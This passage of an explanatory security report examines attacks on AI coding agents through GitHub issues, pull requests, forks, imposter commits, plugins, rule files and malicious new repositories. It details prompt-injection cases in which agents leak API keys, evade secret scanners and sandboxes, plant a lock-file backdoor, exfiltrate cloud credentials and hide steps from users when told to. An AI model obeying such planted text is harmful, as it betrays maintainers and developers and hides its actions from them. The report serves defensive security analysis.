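Five runs can show that an attack works, but they give only a rough estimate of how often. Using the researchers' 95% confidence interval, an attack that fails all five times could still have a true success rate as high as 43.4%, and one that succeeds all five times could have a rate as low as 56.6%. The zeros in the table therefore don't mean that a model is safe. The researchers also reworded two attacks ten times each and ran every version once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the reworded files worked and all the reworded descriptions failed, so the results are unlikely to depend on a lucky choice of words, at least for that model.

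The results apply more narrowly than the table suggests because they depend on the workflow settings. Google's published example for Gemini uses `pull_request`, but the researchers changed it to `pull_request_target`, an option that Google documents with a security warning. Without this change, a pull request from a fork would have had no access to the secrets. The theft of the Gemini key therefore applies only to projects that also use `pull_request_target`.

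The Claude and Codex workflows kept `pull_request`, and the paper doesn't really settle whether its results for those two agents apply to strangers' forks. If GitHub withholds secrets from those forks, a reviewer that gets its model key from the secrets can't run on them. The results seem to apply to strangers only where a project has supplied the key another way, for example by using `pull_request_target` and then fetching the contributor's files. Projects that want automatic reviews of outside contributions have to do something like this. But a project that copied the standard Claude or Codex example unchanged may be safer from a stranger's fork than the table implies, because the agent doesn't work there.

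### Stealing credentials through ordinary text

Several attacks that security researchers disclosed in 2026 suggest that issues and comments are less safe than a maintainer with a strong model might conclude from the evidence so far.

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, April 2026) described attacks on three widely used agents. The first was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests. It inserted the pull request's title directly into the model's prompt, placed no limits on the agent's tools, and let programs that the agent started inherit its credentials. When Guan put instructions in the title, the agent posted the project's Anthropic key and GitHub token in a comment, presenting them as a security finding.

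Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and blocked the command Guan had used. It also said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan points out that another command reveals the same information, so he recommends listing the few tools an agent may use instead of forbidding dangerous ones.

He then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on other agents. The group used an issue and a series of comments to get Google's Gemini action to publish its own API key.

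The third target was GitHub's Copilot agent, which writes code for issues that a maintainer assigns to it. GitHub had given this agent three extra protections, which removed credentials from the shell's environment, scanned the agent's work for secrets before uploading it, and restricted the network to approved sites. The attack still worked because other processes on the machine held the credentials, the scanner didn't recognise them in encoded form, and the approved sites included GitHub itself, where the agent uploads its work. Copilot opened a pull request containing four credentials. GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue, then reopened it and paid him $500, describing the weakness as an architectural limitation that it had already identified.

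In all three attacks the stolen data left through GitHub, so the attacker needed no outside server. Willison's third condition for data theft is a way to communicate with the outside. A reviewing agent that can post comments on a public project meets that condition, even if its access to the rest of the internet is blocked.

Guan acknowledges that GitHub doesn't give secrets to a fork's pull request by default, so his first attack threatens only projects that have changed that default. The Gemini attack started from an issue, where the default doesn't apply. The Copilot attack needed a maintainer to assign the issue, but the maintainer was unlikely to notice the instructions because they were in an HTML comment.

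Microsoft found a related weakness in Claude Code Action after seeing injection attempts against AI workflows in public repositories. Anthropic had anticipated this kind of attack and could run the agent's shell commands in a sandbox with the credentials removed. But the agent's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the main process, which still held the Anthropic key.

Microsoft's researchers tested a workflow that accepted text from people without write access, which turned on Anthropic's protection. They presented their request as a compliance review and asked for the key in a slightly altered form, so that neither the model nor GitHub's secret scanner recognised it as a key. The agent read the key and repeated it. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128, which blocks reads of certain system files.

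Copilot, Claude Code Action and Gemini CLI share a design mistake. They all removed credentials from the programs that the agent starts, but left them within reach in another process. In Gemini CLI, Isbarov and colleagues recovered the key from the parent process, which had started the agent's commands. Developers seem to have assumed that an agent can only reach what its shell can reach. Removing credentials from the shell is still worthwhile, but it won't stop an attacker who knows where else to look.

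### Attacks on the vendors' own repositories

*Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Novee found critical flaws in the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, where each company was running its own agent in the default configuration. An attacker needed only to file an issue. These findings, which Novee presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, weaken the objection that most of these researchers attacked repositories they had built for the purpose and that a competent team would configure its agents better.

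For Claude Code, the issue led to the attacker running code on the runner and stealing GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic released several patches during the disclosure process, which ended with the catalogue entry CVE-2026-54316. According to SC Media, one later flaw let an attacker smuggle data out in requests to a Hugging Face repository the attacker controlled. Google rated its flaw 10, the maximum severity score, and changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when no person is present.

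OpenAI used Codex to spot duplicate issues in a multi-stage workflow. Underhill reports that AGENTS.md was writable in this workflow, so an attacker's instructions could persist in it from one stage to the next. An outsider could therefore put an instruction in an issue, without submitting a file, and a later stage could read it as project guidance, which models obey far more readily in Isbarov and colleagues' tests. OpenAI has since separated the stages and now documents AGENTS.md as an untrusted input, but other projects with similar workflows may still have the problem.

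### When the agent writes the backdoor

An attacker may not need a project's credentials to compromise its users. In 2025, Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* demonstrated an attack in which Copilot adds the malicious code. The security company built a small web application for the test and opened an issue asking for Spanish and French support. The maintainer sees a polite, reasonable request and assigns it to Copilot.

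The issue also contained hidden text that imitated a conversation between a user and an assistant. The supposed user asks the assistant to install a particular translation package and then run a script to check the installation for security. The user says the script only works if nobody knows about it, so the assistant must never mention it. The supposed assistant agrees. Copilot received this text along with the real issue and could not reliably tell that the conversation had never taken place.

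Copilot added the translations and ran the script, which changed the project's lock file. A lock file records the exact version of each dependency and often its download address. Programs generate these files, and reviewers seldom read them closely. The script replaced one address so that the project would download a tampered copy of a legitimate package. Copilot's pull request appeared to add an ordinary translation feature. Once a maintainer merged and deployed it, the attacker could run commands on the web server.

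This change came from the maintainer's own agent, in response to a task she had assigned, and most of it was the work she had asked for. It would therefore probably get a less careful reading than a suspicious change from an unknown account. Checking who submitted a pull request doesn't help much if an outsider wrote the request that prompted it.

Trail of Bits also found that GitHub removed HTML comments before passing an issue to Copilot, so the firm hid the text in another kind of markup. Guan's attack the following year succeeded with an HTML comment, which means GitHub's filtering had either changed or had a gap. Either way, a maintainer couldn't have relied on GitHub to remove text she couldn't see.

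### Why text still works against models that resist it

Isbarov and colleagues found that strong models refuse instructions in pull-request text, yet Guan, Microsoft, Novee and Trail of Bits all got agents to follow text of this kind. Differences between the models may partly explain this. Guan's attacks and the Trail of Bits demonstration came before GitInject, and their reports contain little information about which models the agents used. But Microsoft's attack worked on Claude Code Action, where every GitInject attempt at theft through pull-request and issue text had failed.

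I think an outsider's pull request, issue or comment is risky mainly because a determined attacker adapts to the target. Isbarov and colleagues tried a few attacks and warn that a failure means only that the particular attack didn't work.

A project's workflow files are usually public, so an attacker can study the agent's tools and instructions before writing anything. Microsoft's researchers worded their request to get past two defences they expected, the model's tendency to withhold keys and GitHub's scanner. Trail of Bits asked Copilot to describe how its prompt was laid out, then wrote a fake conversation that matched the layout.

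The form of the request matters too. An agent that reviews code has no reason to obey a description that tells it to print a password, but an agent assigned to an issue is supposed to do what the issue asks. A malicious step can then look like part of the job, as the installation check did in the Trail of Bits attack. Singh, Yang and Chen tested this with malicious versions of six issues from two real Python projects. According to *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests* (2026), most of the attacks succeeded in 4,176 runs on three commercial coding agents. *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), a later post on the same blog, gives a different overall rate, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even so, the results give little reason to assume that GitInject's reassuring numbers for agents that review changes also apply to agents that carry out requests.

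Attackers can also keep trying. If a model refuses malicious instructions 19 times out of 20, an attacker who files ten different issues has about a 40% chance that at least one works, assuming the attempts are independent. Filing them takes only the effort of writing them, although a burst of odd issues may attract a maintainer's attention. One success can be enough to expose a key that remains valid until somebody notices and replaces it.

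The harm a successful attack can do depends on the software around the model. In Guan's first attack, the agent could run any command and its programs inherited every credential, so one mistake by the model exposed them all. The same mistake in an agent that can only label issues would produce a wrong label. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they don't change what the agent can do when one occurs.

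## What does it change that code comes from a fork?

A fork looks like the original project and shares most of its code, but its owner can add anything without asking the original's maintainers. An agent therefore has good reason to trust the shared code as much as it trusts the original, and much less reason to trust the additions. It can usually tell the shared code from the additions in a few seconds.

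GitHub stores a project together with its forks, so anyone can use the original project's address to download a commit that exists only in a stranger's fork. An agent that fetches "project X at commit Y" may get code that X's maintainers have never seen.

### What a fork keeps and what it loses

An agent reading the files in a new fork sees little that distinguishes it from the original. The fork normally has the same name under a different account, the same README and the same history, including the contributors' names. The README may also display badges with the original's test results and download figures.

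According to *Clarifications to "About forks"*, a revision of GitHub's documentation, a fork's owner can add collaborators or rename files without affecting the original. The original's review rules are repository settings, so the fork doesn't inherit them, but it does copy the files that describe them. A fork can therefore contain a guide that says two maintainers review every change, even though the fork's owner is free to ignore it. The fork also misses later security fixes unless its owner brings them in.

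A familiar name in the commit history doesn't prove that person made the commit. Git records whatever author and committer names it is given, so a fork's owner can attribute a new commit to a respected maintainer. GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which GitHub also records the account that uploaded each commit. So far, only GitHub Enterprise customers can ask to join the preview. An agent that reads the history with Git alone still sees only the claimed author and committer.

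### One commit on top of four thousand

Suppose the developer who wants a project running reads a forum post recommending a fork of a logging library because the fork fixes a bug. The library has 4,000 commits by 150 people. The fork adds one more, "Update test setup", which changes six lines in a file that runs before the tests. An agent that looks through the history will find years of careful work, and if it samples a few files it will probably see only genuine code, but neither check helps it judge the six lines.

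Git makes a fork's changes easy to find. It identifies each commit by a 40-character hash, computed from the project's files, the commit's details and the previous commit's hash. Altering an old commit would therefore change its hash and the hash of every commit after it. If the fork's 4,000th commit has the same hash as a commit on the original's main branch, the two histories are identical up to that point, and the agent needs to read only what came later.

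To see what a fork changed, the agent fetches a fresh copy of the original, finds the latest commit that both repositories share, and lists the fork's changes since that commit. It shouldn't rely on the fork's README to locate the original. GitHub displays a "forked from" line under a fork's name, and package registries usually link to a project's repository. If someone downloads a project and uploads it as a new repository, the copy has the same history but no "forked from" line, so a missing line doesn't mean the code is original.

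The agent should make the comparison before it runs anything from the fork or loads the fork's configuration. It should also check which upstream commits the fork lacks, because they may include security fixes.

Even when a fork differs from the original repository by only a few lines, one changed line in the dependency list can bring in thousands of lines of code from elsewhere, and added text can contain instructions for the agent. If the fork's owner has rewritten its history, the last commit it shares with the original may be years old, and the agent will have to compare the files directly.

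### How a fork's commit appears under the original's address

The security company Chainguard explains in *What the fork?* that GitHub creates forks using a Git feature called alternates, which lets one repository borrow stored data from another instead of making a full copy. The original and its forks therefore share their commits, which makes forking fast and lets maintainers fetch a contributor's pull request without first connecting to the contributor's fork.

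Anyone who knows the hash of a commit in a fork can request the commit through the original repository's address, even if its author never opened a pull request. GitHub looks up the hash in the store that the original shares with its forks and sends the code.

Deleting the fork doesn't remove the commit. *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* (Leon, 2024) describes forking a public repository, adding a commit, deleting the fork and then retrieving the commit through the original. An attacker could do the same and leave no fork for a suspicious developer to inspect. Secrets that people commit by mistake also stay exposed. Leon's company, Truffle Security, looked at three commonly forked repositories from a large AI company and found 40 working API keys in deleted forks. So if an agent commits a key to a public fork, deleting the fork isn't enough, and the owner has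 to replace the key.

In 2020 a prankster used the shared store to make a commit appear under the address of GitHub's own repository for copyright notices. The commit listed Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, as its author and contained what looked like GitHub's source code. Some press reports speculated that someone had broken into GitHub. GitHub denied this and said the code was a version it distributes to customers.

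Chainguard calls commits like this imposter commits, because they appear to belong to the original repository but come from a fork. ramimac.me's *Fork Commit Detector*, a tool for checking individual commits, uses that name only when someone means to deceive. It uses "fork commit" for any commit that is in GitHub's store but not on any branch of the repository being checked. Many of those are harmless, such as changes from a pull request that the maintainers never merged.

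### What "project X at commit Y" proves

Developers often pin outside code, which means referring to it by project name and commit hash. The hash guarantees that the code won't change later, because different code would have a different hash, but it doesn't identify who wrote the code. The project name doesn't either, because GitHub looks up the hash in a store that the project shares with its forks, so the commit may never have been on one of the project's own branches.

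Chainguard demonstrated this with a workflow that appeared to use GitHub's own action for fetching code, pinned to a full commit hash. The commit actually came from a fork, but GitHub ran it as part of the original action. The forked code could therefore also bypass settings that restrict a project to actions from trusted publishers.

Package managers have the same problem. In *The Fork Awakens*, Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, shows that npm, Bun and pip can install a package directly from a GitHub address and a commit hash, and will accept a fork's commit under the original repository's name. GitHub's website displays a warning when a commit is on none of the repository's branches, but the API that package managers use does not, so they can't pass the warning on. Eriksen proposes an optional strict mode in which GitHub would refuse requests for commits that exist only in a fork.

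The attacker still has to get someone to use the hash. Chainguard expected this to take social engineering or carelessness, for example a maintainer accepting a pull request that updates a workflow to a bad commit. The reviewer sees one 40-character string replace another, next to a name she trusts. An agent could make the same mistake, and it is also exposed to instructions that no reviewer sees. If a README or an issue contains an instruction to install a well-known project at the attacker's commit, a rule that allows installations from that project won't block the installation.

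A code signature doesn't necessarily help either. Chainguard notes that a person's valid signature is also valid in her own fork, and that GitHub signs many commits made through its website with a single shared key. To rule out a fork, the signature would have to identify the repository as well as the person.

The more direct check is whether the commit is on a branch of the original. An agent can make a fresh clone of the original and use Git to list the branches that contain the hash. If there are none, the agent needs to find out why, because ignoring such commits would mean missing real attacks. The reason may well be innocent, though. StepSecurity, a company that protects workflows, found that numerous popular actions publish releases from commits that belong to no branch, so rejecting all such commits would block a good deal of legitimate software.

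### Imposter commits in real attacks

Attackers have mostly used imposter commits together with tags, the version labels that projects attach to particular commits. In March 2025, attackers gained write access to tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists changed files, and moved its tags to a malicious commit outside the project's branches. According to *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026), 23,000 repositories referred to the action by tag, and the malicious code copied their secrets into public build logs.

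The attackers could already change the project, so they didn't need a fork to gain access. According to StepSecurity, the fork helped them avoid scrutiny, since a change to the main branch might have prompted a review. A maintainer who checked only the main branch would have seen nothing unusual.

The technique still worked in May 2026. The Hacker News' *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials* (2026) reports that attackers moved every tag of an action called issues-helper to an imposter commit, whose code read credentials from the runner's memory and sent them to an outside server. They did the same to 15 tags of a second action from the same publisher. Workflows pinned to the hash of a known good commit were unaffected.

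Pinning is still worth doing because it protects against an attacker who moves a tag after the developer has chosen a version. GitHub's *Secure use* guide recommends it for this reason. Pinning doesn't help a developer or an agent who chooses a bad hash, and the guide also tells users to verify that the hash comes from the action's own repository and not from a fork.

### Whether GitHub has changed the behaviour

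GitHub seems to have left the shared store unchanged and added precautions. Chainguard reported the problem on 8 September 2022, and GitHub responded by changing its documentation. It had already stopped accepting shortened hashes for actions, in 2021 according to *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026). A short hash is easier for an attacker to match with a commit of their own.

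Since August 2025, GitHub has let administrators require full commit hashes in every workflow (GitHub, 2025). This makes moved tags less dangerous, but a fork's commit also has a full hash, so it can meet this requirement. According to *GitHub Actions is the weakest link*, the runner still accepted such commits in April 2026, and as of June GitHub still asked users in its guide to check a commit's origin themselves.

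*GitHub Actions is the weakest link* proposes that GitHub check whether an action's commit is on a branch of the original repository before running it. This check would have stopped the tj-actions attack as it was carried out. It would also break the many genuine releases that StepSecurity found outside any branch, unless their maintainers changed how they publish. GitHub could reasonably phase in the check, starting with an API warning that would break nothing.

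Other recent changes address a different danger, in which a workflow runs a fork's code with access to the original project's secrets. GitHub's checkout action has blocked common forms of this since June 2026 (GitHub, 2026), and GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announces that public repositories will block the riskier `pull_request_target` trigger by default. Neither change stops an agent from fetching a fork's commit under the original project's name.

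### Plugin4Shell

A pin can also fail because the agent never checks which code it received. *Plugin4Shell*, a report by the security company AIR published on 17 September 2026, describes this flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four can install plugins, add-ons that run with the agent's permissions. A plugin marketplace reviews a version and pins its hash, and the agent is supposed to install exactly that commit.

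The agents requested the right hash from Git but didn't check that they had received the matching commit. Git allows branch names that look like hashes, and in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, an attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could use such a name to make Git select a malicious branch. Gemini CLI had a different weakness in how it fetched commits, with the same result. Claude Code and Codex also update plugins in the background by default, so the malicious version could arrive without the user doing anything.

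The attack, as AIR describes it, does not involve forks. The attacker needs control of the plugin's own repository, either by publishing a harmless plugin and changing it later or by taking over someone else's. GitHub rejects branch names that look like full hashes, so plugins hosted there can't be used for the version of the attack that affects Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) notes that Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow such names.

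The two problems need different checks. In Plugin4Shell, the agent gets a commit whose hash differs from the pinned one, so comparing the hashes would expose the attack. An imposter commit matches the pinned hash, so the agent has to check where the commit came from.

AIR sells protection against malicious plugins, so it has an interest in making the flaw sound serious. But Anthropic and OpenAI both fixed the flaw, in Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published. According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its platform blocks the misleading names, and the researchers objected that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. Google has retired Gemini CLI and doesn't plan to fix the flaw there, so anyone still using the tool remains exposed.

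### Forks as malware copies and testing grounds

Attackers can also copy projects in bulk and wait for people to pick the wrong one. In February 2024 the security company Apiiro reported a campaign that had affected more than 100,000 GitHub repositories. The attackers copied existing projects, added malware, uploaded them under the same names and then forked each copy thousands of times. GitHub automatically removed most of the copies, but there were so many that thousands remained.

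A more recent campaign borrowed credibility by renaming existing repositories, so a search for forks of a known project wouldn't have found them. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports that 391 accounts renamed about 1,461 repositories on 6 October 2026 to attract people looking for pirated software. At least 225 of those accounts also appeared in a separate campaign that used stolen access tokens.

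An attacker can also use a fork to rehearse an attack. Microsoft found an injection attempt in a fork of a major open-source documentation project, where an AI agent handled new issues and could search files, read them and open pull requests. The attacker's issue asked for "diagnostic telemetry" and gave the agent steps to follow. The agent followed them and added an invisible image tag to a documentation page. If someone had merged the change, the page would have run code in visitors' browsers and sent the attacker the session tokens that keep those visitors logged in.

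Microsoft believes the actor was using the fork to test which attacks worked. That is plausible, because a fork copies the original's workflow files and lets an attacker practise on a similar setup without alerting the original's maintainers. But Microsoft leaves open whether the actor meant to exploit the weakness or disclose it. Security researchers also test attacks on repositories they control, as Isbarov and colleagues did, so readers can't tell from a hostile issue in a fork alone who wrote it or why. An agent exploring the fork could obey the issue whatever the writer's intent.

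### When the fork is the right code to use

Most forks have nothing to do with this. They are the normal route for outside contributions, so an agent that refused to read them could hardly help a maintainer with pull requests. Many other forks are unchanged personal copies, which the comparison with the original will show immediately.

Sometimes the fork is the safer choice. PIL, once the usual Python library for handling images, had its last release in 2009. Pillow began as a fork of it the following year and is still maintained. An agent that always preferred the original would choose software that has had no security fixes for well over a decade.

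Comparing such a fork with its original doesn't help much, because they differ by years of work, which no one could read in a few minutes. The agent has to judge the fork as a separate project, by who maintains it now and how they review changes. The inherited history doesn't show either, because it describes the people who ran the old project.

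## Why does it matter that a repository is new?

An agent has little besides the files to judge a new repository by, and the harmful part may not be in them. Nobody has run the code and complained yet, and GitHub has had little time to take the repository down. Most new repositories are harmless, and the danger comes mainly from those that attackers steer people towards, for example with a fake job offer or the name of a popular tool.

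### What a new repository lacks

Past users matter most because they can report harm without understanding how it happened. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) shows a repository whose README suggested a blockchain application but whose code stole cryptocurrency. Someone, presumably a victim, had opened an issue warning that it contained malware. Later visitors could read the warning, at least until the owner deleted it, but the first victims had no such warning.

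A new repository also lacks independent reviewers. In an established project, contributors read an installation script when it breaks or when they want to change it, and one of them may notice something odd. This has seldom happened in a week-old repository.

The owner may have no track record either, and so no reputation to lose. The account's age is a poor substitute for one, since Nakibly and Babo found that the accounts behind hidden attacks in issues and pull requests had a median age of 2.8 years.

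Finally, scanners and moderators need time to act, so a harmful repository may still be online while it is new. Hao He and colleagues identified 18,617 repositories that had probably bought stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. By January 2025, 90.42% of these repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5.03% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. In 83.9% of cases, the first and last recorded activity were less than ten days apart.

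### A chain of ordinary steps

A demonstration from June 2026 shows how much can go wrong even when the files look harmless. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, describe an attack on Claude Code that they developed at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI. The repository claims to contain a deployment platform. A developer copies the link and asks Claude Code to get the project running, and the agent does the rest without her:

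1. It reads the setup notes, which list two steps: install the requirements, then run an initialisation command. The notes are in plain view, and plenty of real projects have similar ones.
2. It installs the requirements and tries to use the program, which stops with an error because nobody has initialised it.
3. The error message includes the initialisation command, so the agent runs it as a routine repair.
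4. The command starts a script in the repository. The script looks up a text record in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. The attacker owns the domain and can write anything in the record.
5. The script runs the text it receives as a command. This opens a reverse shell, a connection from the developer's computer through which the attacker can type commands with her permissions.

She sees two status messages on her screen, one that the platform is initialising and one that the environment is ready. Meanwhile, the attacker can copy her API keys and install a backdoor.

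The agent never has to do anything that looks unrelated to its task, because the developer wants to get the project running and the initialisation command seems to be the way to do that.

### Why neither a scan nor the agent finds the payload

A file scanner examines only what is in the repository, so it misses the command that opens the connection, which is in the DNS record. The attacker can leave the record empty while people inspect the project and add the command later. Changing the record doesn't create a commit, so comparing versions of the repository won't reveal the change. The DNS lookup is also unlikely to stand out in network monitoring, because computers make such lookups constantly.

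The agent is three steps away from the payload. It judges the initialisation command, which starts the script that fetches the record. Even if the agent read the script first, it would learn that the script fetches text but not what the text will be.

Hall and Engelbrecht go too far, though, when they write that the repository contains no malicious code and that every file passes review. The script runs whatever an outside server returns, and a careful reviewer would object to this regardless of what the server returned that day. An agent that read the script first might notice the problem, but it might still run the script. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Codex often ran poisoned files that it had already read. Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often, since they don't report how many times they tried it. They also don't report which version of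 Claude Code they used or whether they ran any scanner on the repository.

One recommendation is that agents show the user what a setup command will actually run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. Showing the scripts seems practical, but showing the downloads is harder because an attacker's server can return harmless text when the agent checks and different text a minute later when the script runs. People who had already run the project would be a better source of warnings about this attack, but a repository has no such users on its first day online.

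### Coding tests from fake recruiters

An attacker with a new repository has to bring victims to it, and a job interview is an effective way to do so because candidates who want the job have a strong reason to follow instructions. According to Microsoft (2026), attackers pose as recruiters from cryptocurrency trading firms or AI companies and instruct candidates to clone and run a package from GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket. The package installs a backdoor. In newer versions of the attack, the candidate opens the project in VS Code and accepts its trust prompt, and the project's configuration then starts the attack.

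Elastic Security Labs found a variant after attackers sent job offers to members of Elastic's community Slack. The assignments looked like harmless projects, but the attackers had hidden malicious code in SVG image files. Someone checking the project before running it would naturally focus on the source code, and an agent might too.

These attacks can spread from new repositories to old ones. Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* describes how the malware spreads through an infected developer's own repositories and can reach her employer's code and the open-source projects she works on. The next victim may therefore get the malware from a repository with a long and genuine history.

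The victims in these three reports are people, but in *The Take-Home Test* (2026), by the security company Mitiga, an AI agent carries out the theft. The report describes a fake assignment with a working website, full documentation, issue templates and no malware. The attackers put instructions for agents in Cursor's rules file, in CLAUDE.md and in hidden comments in the README. The candidate opened the project in Cursor, where the agent could run commands without approval, and asked how to run the project locally.

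The agent read her cloud credentials, looked up which account they belonged to, listed the company's servers and searched for more secrets. It then sent what it had found to a tool server that the repository's configuration had connected it to. This all took 1 minute and 51 seconds. The planted text also included an instruction not to mention the step, and the company's security software raised no alert because a developer might run each of these commands on an ordinary day. The stolen credentials included a long-lived key for an automated deployment account, which kept working after the theft and didn't require access to her computer.

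This case most closely matches that of a developer exploring a stranger's code with an agent, but there is little evidence for it. Mitiga doesn't name the victim or link the attack to any known group, and no one else has confirmed the account. Mitiga also offers a tool that scans for such instructions. The account is plausible because each step resembles something researchers have demonstrated elsewhere. The attack also depended on a setting that the candidate controlled. If Cursor had asked before each command, she would have seen a request to read her credentials file when she had asked about starting a website.

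### Copies of tools that people are looking for

Other attackers wait for people to search. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes FakeGit, an operation with about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories disguised as ordinary software. More than 800 of them posed as tool servers or as skills, which are instructions that teach an agent a particular task. Public catalogues of AI tools listed these fakes more than 600 times, so people could find them without searching GitHub.

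The Hacker News (2026) reports that the fake repositories offered connections to Gmail and WhatsApp, and tools for workplace products such as Databricks and Docker. Their READMEs gave what looked like normal setup instructions, which led to a ZIP file containing malware. About 6,600 accounts had created the repositories, little more than one each, so checking an owner's other projects would seldom have exposed the fraud. Blocking an account would have removed only one or two repositories.

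The agents in this campaign played a different role from the one in Mitiga's account. Hive Pro's *When Your AI Agent Hands You the Malware* (2026) reports that agents found the repositories on their own and passed the attackers' installation instructions to their users. An agent can cause harm this way without running anything. A user who would be wary of an unfamiliar download may trust one her assistant recommended.

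Island measured more than 14 million downloads, which The Hacker News says came from files in about 200 of the repositories. The total covers the whole operation, not only the fake AI tools, and many of the downloads may never have led to an infection. It shows that a new repository can reach a very large audience, but it doesn't measure how many people got there through an agent.

### Bought stars and borrowed names

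Developers often use stars to choose between projects, but merchants sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. To find fake stars, He et al. looked for accounts that had starred one repository and done almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that had starred the same repositories at around the same time. They found about 6 million suspected fake stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. When they tested the method on a malware campaign that others had already exposed, it found 81% of the repositories.

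Purchases of fake stars increased sharply in 2024. In July of that year, 3,499 repositories had fake-star campaigns, which was 16.66% of all repositories that received at least 50 stars that month.

Most of these repositories were probably malicious, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers couldn't inspect the ones that had disappeared, so they judged them by their names, which mostly suggested pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats. Similar repositories that were still online contained malware. Of 299 remaining repositories they sampled, 31.1% were spam or phishing, and many of the others were AI projects, tools and tutorials whose owners may just have wanted to look popular.

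Fake stars also worked less well than buyers may have hoped. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared in an archive of GitHub's Trending page, though the archive covers just five programming languages. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with a 0.07% increase in real ones the following month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars. Over the longer term, fake stars were associated with fewer real ones.

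The study concerns people, not agents. But an agent that compares search results by star count would be easy to mislead, because the count doesn't show who gave the stars or when. The owner of a week-old repository can buy a few hundred stars far more easily than produce years of issues, pull requests and comments. He et al. found that repositories with fake stars had very little such activity.

An attacker can also take over a name that people already trust. When a developer renames or deletes her GitHub account, the old name can become available to others. Someone who registers it and creates a repository with the old title may receive visitors from tutorials and installation guides that still link to the original. The files can be a copy of the originals with a few lines added. The creation date is a useful clue, because a repository newer than the pages that link to it can't be the one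 their authors meant.

### Packages that models invent or that attackers suggest

Language models sometimes write code that imports a nonexistent package. If an attacker registers the invented name, the next agent to make the same mistake may install the attacker's package. But the attacker has to guess which names models will invent, and may wait a long time for a victim.

In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct method, PackHallu, in which the attacker chooses the package's name. Developers often download agent instruction files shared by strangers. The researchers added text to such files telling the agent to use their package in place of a common one, such as the numerical library NumPy. They had a language model rewrite the text repeatedly until it worked well on their own agent,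 and then tried it on others.

The agents ran with human approval switched off. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 imported the planted package in 31% to 59% of tasks, depending on which package it replaced. Cursor imported it in 69% to 98%. These tasks involved writing a program from scratch. When agents had to change an existing codebase with many files, the average rate dropped to 18.6%, probably because the planted text made up a smaller part of what they read. The lower figure is more relevant to an agent exploring a repository, although it is based on only 43 tasks.

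The researchers examined 87 of Claude Code's attempts to use NumPy. The attack succeeded in 27, and in three of those the agent recognised the text as an injection but complied anyway. In another 33, the agent first tried the planted package, found that it wasn't installed, and went back to the real one. It noticed the attack and refused in only 16. An agent quicker to install missing packages would presumably have fallen for the attack much more often, so the attack's overall failure rate overstates Claude Code's caution.

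Well-known packages were generally harder to replace, which Wang and colleagues attribute to models having seen them more often in training. The injection detector with the best balance between missed attacks and false alarms still missed 21% of the malicious files and flagged 11% of the harmless ones. Another flagged 34% of the harmless files, because a normal instruction file consists of orders to an agent and so resembles an attack.

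No real users were at risk in this study because the researchers hosted the packages on a private copy of Python's package registry, and the packages only printed a message. On the public registry, moderators might remove such a package before many agents installed it, but the first users would have the least protection, as with a new repository.

### A scan that found no attacks

The best evidence that new repositories are safe comes from Nakibly and Babo. Their main study covered READMEs of popular projects, and they suspected it might miss attackers who prefer throwaway repositories. So they sampled 354,583 repositories created between 16 and 22 October 2026 and scanned the READMEs of 250,000 of them for text that GitHub hides from readers. They found hidden passages in 11,955 repositories. A language model flagged 459 distinct passages as possibly aimed at AI agents, but the researchers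 reviewed them all by hand and found no attacks. A separate review of invisible characters found none either.

They conclude that "obscure new repositories are not where attackers operate". This goes well beyond what the scan can support.

One problem is that even this large sample is small for such rare attacks. Nakibly and Babo found attacks in four of two million popular repositories. At that rate, 250,000 repositories would contain half an attack on average, so a scan would probably find nothing even if new repositories were as dangerous as popular ones. Finding none in a random sample of this size is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate of up to 12 per million, six times the rate in the popular repositories.

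The scan also covered only one kind of attack. Nakibly and Babo acknowledge that their counts leave out visible instructions, code and agents' instruction files, which is where attackers put most of the hostile material in the cases described above:

| Case | Victims | Location of the hostile part | Could the scan have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration | An agent, in a test | Visible setup notes, a script, a DNS record | No |
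| Fake coding tests (Microsoft, Elastic Security Labs) | People | Package code, image files | No |
| Fake coding test (Mitiga) | A candidate, through her agent | Instruction files, tool-server configuration, hidden README comments | Only the comments |
| FakeGit (Island) | People, some on an agent's advice | ZIP files, visible README instructions | No |
| Repositories with bought stars (He and colleagues) | People | Code, downloads | No |
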